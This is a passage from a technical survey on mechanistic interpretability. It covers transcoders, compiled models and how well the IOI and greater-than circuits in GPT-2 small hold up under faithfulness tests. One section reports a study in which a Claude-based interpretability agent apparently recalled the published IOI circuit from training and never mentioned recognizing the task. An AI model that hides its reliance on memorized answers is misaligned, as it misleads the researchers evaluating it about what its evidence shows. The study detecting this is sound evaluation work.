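When the inputs are random and mostly zero, a transcoder finds these neurons easily. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this input and produces the whole output, although the network processes the input like any other. The sparsity penalty again favors this solution, because the extra feature handles the input with one active unit instead of three.

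A small change to the input exposes the error. Lowering the first number from 1 to 0.9 changes only the first output of the network, while the memorizing feature reads all three numbers together and changes all three outputs. Olah therefore added a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the network's and the transcoder's responses to small changes:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2$$

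Each $J$ is a table of how strongly every output responds to every input. This removed the memorizing feature but left some other features slightly distorted. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that transcoders for Gemma 3 also fell short on this kind of measure, so we can't use a per-layer transcoder to determine what a CLT got wrong in Gemma 2.

Olah points out that a per-layer transcoder's mechanism can differ only so much from the model's, because the transcoder has to match the model's true state after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has to match that state too, but its features can compute the answer several layers early, so its mechanism can differ more.

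### Compiled and semi-synthetic models

Setting weights by hand is practical only for very small networks. *Tracr* introduced a compiler that turns human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer. O'Neill and Bui tested their head-ranking method on four compiled models: one reverses a list, one sorts it, one sorts it by how often each token occurs, and one tracks how common a token has been so far. The method separated the circuit's parts from the rest perfectly in all four, with a ROC AUC of 1.0.

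The test was much easier than IOI, as they acknowledge. A compiled model does only one task, so no prompt can switch its circuit off. They therefore had to create the negative examples by altering activations. They set the queries, keys and values to zero wherever the model's weights were in use, and added random noise wherever the weights were all zero. As a result, the circuit's parts varied only in the positive examples, and the unused parts varied only in the negative ones. Checking which activations vary on the positive examples should have given the same answer without an SAE.

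*InterpBench* (2024) provides more realistic models. It has 85 transformers trained with an objective that makes chosen attention heads and MLP layers implement the parts of a compiled circuit. Another model, with six layers of four heads each, implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. No published work seems to have tested SAE or transcoder features on these models. Such a test would have only a partial answer to check the features against, because the training fixes which component does which job but not which directions its features should have.

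*SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from more than 16,000 known features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies, but no circuit connects them. It found that a type of SAE with a more elaborate search for active features reconstructs activations better without learning the true features. Good reconstruction did not guarantee the right circuit in the XOR network either.

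### What changes when a model learns from text

The XOR network has only 16 possible inputs, so a complete lookup table needs very few entries. Language models process far too many different texts for a lookup table to cover, so a CLT trained on one may have to keep the intermediate steps. The toy network also has no attention and no superposition, which is the problem dictionaries are supposed to solve. It proves that a CLT can match every output and still omit a step, but hand-built networks can't show how often this happens in GPT-2.

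In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Training determined what the neurons represent, but the architecture makes each MLP layer's output a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of structure an SAE or transcoder looks for. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given only a short description of a neuron, a language model predicted whether the neuron would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model of equal performance.

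They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with the correct number of features and of active features. For each neuron, they found the learned feature whose output direction was closest to the neuron's own. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. Random directions would score about 0.24, so both methods did better than chance, but neither recovered the neurons exactly, even when given the correct numbers. The transcoder still scored higher when both methods were given the wrong number of active features. This supports using transcoders over SAEs for MLP layers, at least in a small model with this unusual design.

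Korznikov and colleagues know the model's units but not its circuits, which they have to find by ablation. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability of "eat", and at most 50 were enough to reach that level on 14 of 15 further prompts. They tested only single-layer dictionaries, so the results don't show whether a CLT would skip steps in this model. Training a CLT on all five layers and ablating the neurons between them would extend the XOR experiment to a model that learned from text.

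## Tests of the reference circuits themselves

When a dictionary doesn't match the reference circuit in GPT-2 small, the reference circuit itself can be wrong, unlike in a hand-built network. Researchers have tested the IOI circuit more than the greater-than circuit, and the people who found the IOI circuit were the first to test it.

### The original checks on the IOI circuit

The circuit's logit difference differs from the full model's 3.56 by only 0.46, so its 26 heads can do most of the task. This faithfulness score doesn't rule out that the model also uses other heads. For example, if a model has two identical circuits in parallel and answers correctly when either one works, a researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness.

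To catch such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, then compared the average logit differences $F$ that remained:

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = \lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

In the example, removing the known circuit leaves $C$ empty while the model still works, so the score is high. For IOI, the scores were low when Wang and colleagues chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class, such as all the name movers. But when an algorithm picked heads one at a time to maximize the score, the score reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (Faithfulness is also 87%, by coincidence.) The sets the algorithm found usually mixed heads from several classes and were hard to interpret.

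A third check, minimality, tests whether the circuit contains unnecessary heads. For every head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. With that set removed, each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

They also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers and with fewer induction and duplicate-token heads. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete, but the algorithm found similarly high incompleteness scores for both circuits.

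Wang and colleagues wrote that they didn't understand the role of the MLP layers and layer normalization, why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or how induction heads produce the position signal (which SAE features later helped to explain). They also didn't have time to check in the weights that duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens and copy positions. A dictionary with features in any of these places doesn't contradict the circuit, because the circuit doesn't cover them.

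### Prompts that repeat both names

If the circuit drops the repeated name and outputs the other, it should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tried such prompts on the full model, which gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI prompts. Mentioning the repeated name a third time instead did not cause this failure, so the extra sentence alone does not explain the errors.

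*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the IOI circuit on similar prompts. DoubleIO prompts are ordinary IOI prompts with a few words, such as "Mary was happy", added just before the second "John". TripleIO prompts mention Mary once more, which makes the correct answer the most repeated name. The table shows the logit differences.

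| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model gets worse as "Mary" is repeated, but it still gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one. The isolated circuit's performance barely drops, and on TripleIO its logit difference is 2.6 times the model's. The circuit therefore fails to describe the model on these prompts, even though it gives the right answer.

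The way researchers isolate a circuit explains this. They ablate every path outside it, and the circuit's only path into the duplicate-token heads starts at S2, the second "John". Those heads also detect the repeated "Mary" in the full model but can't in the isolated circuit, so the test itself singles out "John" as the name to avoid. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking". It is clearest in S-inhibition head 8.6, which attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit.

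The original search method found the same 26 heads on the new prompts. The circuits only needed extra connections from the additional mentions of "Mary", 10 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO, beyond the original 110. With these connections, the circuit's logit difference was about 77% of the model's on both prompt types.

How the model chooses between two repeated names is less clear. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which helps it choose the correct name. The order of the names also matters. On DoubleIO, the model's logit difference is 2.83 when the correct name comes first and 1.20 when it comes second. Nainani and colleagues suspect that this order effect comes from previous-token head 2.2, which attends more strongly to whichever name came first, but they leave a detailed study to later work.

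The list of heads is therefore more reliable than the list of connections. The original prompts contain only one repeated name, so they could not show that the model uses the same heads for a second one. If a dictionary has a feature for repeated names that is active on the second "Mary", the feature is probably right and the reference circuit is incomplete.

### One circuit with several faithfulness scores

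The 87% for the IOI circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for IOI while keeping the circuit fixed.

The choice between ablating heads and ablating connections made the largest difference to the score. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating the heads outside it. This left every connection between the circuit's own heads intact, including some that aren't part of the circuit, such as the direct connections from the previous-token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated those connections too, the score rose well above 100%, and their forum post, also titled *Transformer circuit faithfulness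 metrics are not robust*, put it close to 150%. At that score, the circuit would have a logit difference of about 5.3 on a prompt where the full model has one of 3.56. O'Neill and Bui's test, which used activations from prompts with a swapped name, had given the same 26 heads a score of 116%.

Other choices mattered as well:

- Using activations from single prompts with three different names, instead of their average, lowered the score.
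- Ablating at every token position, not just those the circuit leaves out, also lowered it.
- Prompts with the correct name second scored higher than prompts with it first.
- Averaging over more prompts for the mean ablation raised the score, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the 87%.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 5 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 3.5/3.5, or 100%. Averaging the two ratios, 83% and 200%, gives 142%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and averaging the ratios gives substantially higher scores for IOI. An average also hides how much the scores vary between prompts. Few individual prompts scored near 100%, and some scored above 10,000%, presumably because the model's own logit difference was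 close to zero.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation helps define the task. With mean ablation over IOI-like prompts, the circuit only has to choose the name. With zero ablation, the circuit also has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. (A reader pointed out that mean ablation over general web text would remove that information too, and one of the authors agreed.)

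The choice of ablation can change which connections count as part of a circuit. In one compiled Tracr model, a connection carries only token positions, which are the same on every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts, but patching from another prompt leaves it unchanged, so the connection doesn't count. Earlier work had defined the correct circuits for two Tracr models by zero ablation but searched for them by patching, and three search methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used connections and patching for both steps, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. Differences in ablation could also cause some of the disagreement between a dictionary and the IOI circuit, since few of the dictionary studies ablate exactly as Wang and colleagues did.

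Circuits made of features have this problem too. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit of sparse features in Pythia-70M had 3.48 times the full model's logit difference on one type of ambiguous sentence. On another type, a circuit in a Gemma model had only 0.07 times the full model's logit difference.

### Stricter tests and worst cases

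In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three statistical tests to the IOI and greater-than circuits. A perfect circuit should score above the full model on about half of the prompts and below it on the rest. When the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to the full model's. Each of the circuit's connections should also matter more than one added at random. Both reference circuits failed all three tests, while two compiled circuits passed them all.

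A circuit that fell short of the model by a tiny amount on every prompt would fail the test of equal performance, so failing it doesn't show that a circuit is badly wrong. The result on unnecessary connections is more useful. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's without making either less faithful, so a feature graph that lacks some of these connections may be no worse. Both circuits were still clearly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model.

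Average scores can also hide prompts on which a circuit fails completely. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched a million pairs of prompts for those with the highest KL divergence between the predictions of the model and the circuit. In each pair, one prompt was the task input and the other supplied the activations outside the circuit.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | Worst divergence | Top answer in the ten worst cases |
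|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | matches the model's in two |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | matches the model's in all ten |

The IOI failures occur on ordinary sentences. After "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model predicts "Tiffany" and the circuit predicts "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But four of the ten worst involve a basketball. In all ten, the correct answer is a woman's name, while the second prompt contains only names usually given to men. The parts outside the circuit may therefore respond more to gender than to romance.

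The test is harsh because the second prompt could have a different place and object from the first. With those held constant, the mean divergence fell to 0.59 for IOI and 0.08 for greater-than, though some IOI cases were still very bad. The greater-than circuit did worst when the start year was late in the century, such as 1694, and the second prompt's year ended in 01. This is expected, because the two prompts then allow very different answers. The greater-than circuit reproduces the model's behaviour more reliably than the IOI circuit but has more connections it doesn't need.

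### Re-examinations from 2026

Recent work has changed the interpretation of some heads. Wang and colleagues thought that backup name movers take over when the regular ones are gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components don't switch on at all. They weaken a signal gradually instead of deleting it, and measure how much a later component contributes to the answer:

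$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is inverted. A head with $\text{own} = 0.1$ and $\gamma = -0.3$ contributes −0.2 normally and 0.1 once the signal is gone. This head opposes the signal all along, and an ablation removes what it opposes. Because the ablation shows only these two points, the head seems to compensate for the loss. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach follow this line, and all seven have a negative $\gamma$. This resembles the earlier finding that the negative name movers have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. A feature in a "backup" head can therefore be active on ordinary prompts without being an error.

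The reference may also be specific to one trained model. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. All six get between 98.9% and 99.8% of IOI prompts right. For each model, the paper looks for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer, meaning that patching those heads from another prompt nearly always makes the model give that prompt's answer. GPT-2 small needs three heads, while each of the others needs two. The difference may be small in practice, because a pair of heads that just misses the threshold counts the same as one that fails completely. At a stricter threshold, one model went from needing two heads to needing three and back to two during training.

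These three heads are consistent with the reference's 26, because a set can carry the final answer without including the heads that compute it. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes the task using subspaces of the activations instead of heads. It finds one small subspace at S2 and another at END in six models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1. Inverting the activations within these subspaces reverses the answer in every model. In five of the models, removing both subspaces reduces performance to near chance, but removing only one leaves much of it intact. In GPT-2 small, the subspace at S2 is enough by itself.

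### Language models that have read the answer

Researchers increasingly use language models to interpret circuits. IOI is an obvious test because its circuit is known, but the models may have learned the answer in training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a research agent from Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025. The agent received the heads of a known circuit, ran its own experiments on each head and described what the head does. GPT-5 then matched the descriptions to the published ones.

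The agent did fairly well on six published circuits, including IOI and greater-than. So did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run experiments. Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit without giving it any data. It correctly listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous-token heads by number, and its only mistakes were two extra duplicate-token heads, 1.4 and 2.2. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit.

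This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the experiments that it recognized the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and gave imperfect descriptions. To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so Claude did use the evidence. Below that level accuracy hardly fell, which may mean that Claude found the pattern despite the noise or that it remembered the answer.

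IOI is therefore no longer a blind test for any method in which a recent language model proposes, labels or judges explanations. Renumbering the heads would stop a model from recognizing head 9.9 by its number, but the model could still guess that some head copies names. Methods that use only GPT-2's weights and activations, such as O'Neill and Bui's ranking, don't have this problem. Labels based on examples of general text, like those of Franco and colleagues, are less affected because the examples don't reveal the task.

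Haklay and colleagues also found that published labels can be wrong. Earlier work had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on general text it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. As an alternative to published labels, they swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, which should be little if the heads do the same job. By this measure, Wang and colleagues' classes for 18 of the GPT-2 heads scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.28 for random groups. This modestly supports the classes without relying on anyone's descriptions.

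### Finding the cause of a disagreement

A dictionary and a reference circuit can disagree because the dictionary is wrong, the reference has a gap, or both are right at different levels of detail. To find out which, a researcher can pick a change for which the two predict different results and make it in the original model, the isolated reference circuit, and a version of the model that runs on the dictionary's reconstructions without error terms.

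| Dictionary matches the model | Reference matches the model | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | error in the dictionary |
| yes | no | gap in the reference |
| yes | yes | different levels of detail |

If neither matches, both need correcting. The XOR network is an example of the first row. Setting one intermediate value to zero changed the network's answer but not the cross-layer transcoder's.

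DoubleIO could be an example of the second. Repeating "Mary" lowers the model's logit difference by 1.37 but the reference circuit's by only 0.40. If a dictionary with a feature for the second "Mary" reproduced the larger drop, and removing that feature from the original model undid much of the drop, the reference circuit would be incomplete. Nobody seems to have run this test with a dictionary.

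The third row needs one more step, because two descriptions can predict the same result while describing different routes through the model. The researcher should ablate the reference's heads and check whether the feature or subspace loses its information. For example, if the subspace at END describes the same mechanism as the S-inhibition heads, it should no longer distinguish the two names after those heads are ablated. If it still does, the information arrives by another route and the reference is incomplete.

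The results depend on the procedure, so the ablation has to be the same in all three places and has to match whether the circuit is specified by heads or by connections. The circuit and the model should also be compared prompt by prompt, since the IOI circuit can match the model on average but fail on individual sentences. It also helps to patch in both directions that Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish, noising and denoising, because a feature with a duplicate elsewhere in the model can pass the denoising test but fail the noising test.
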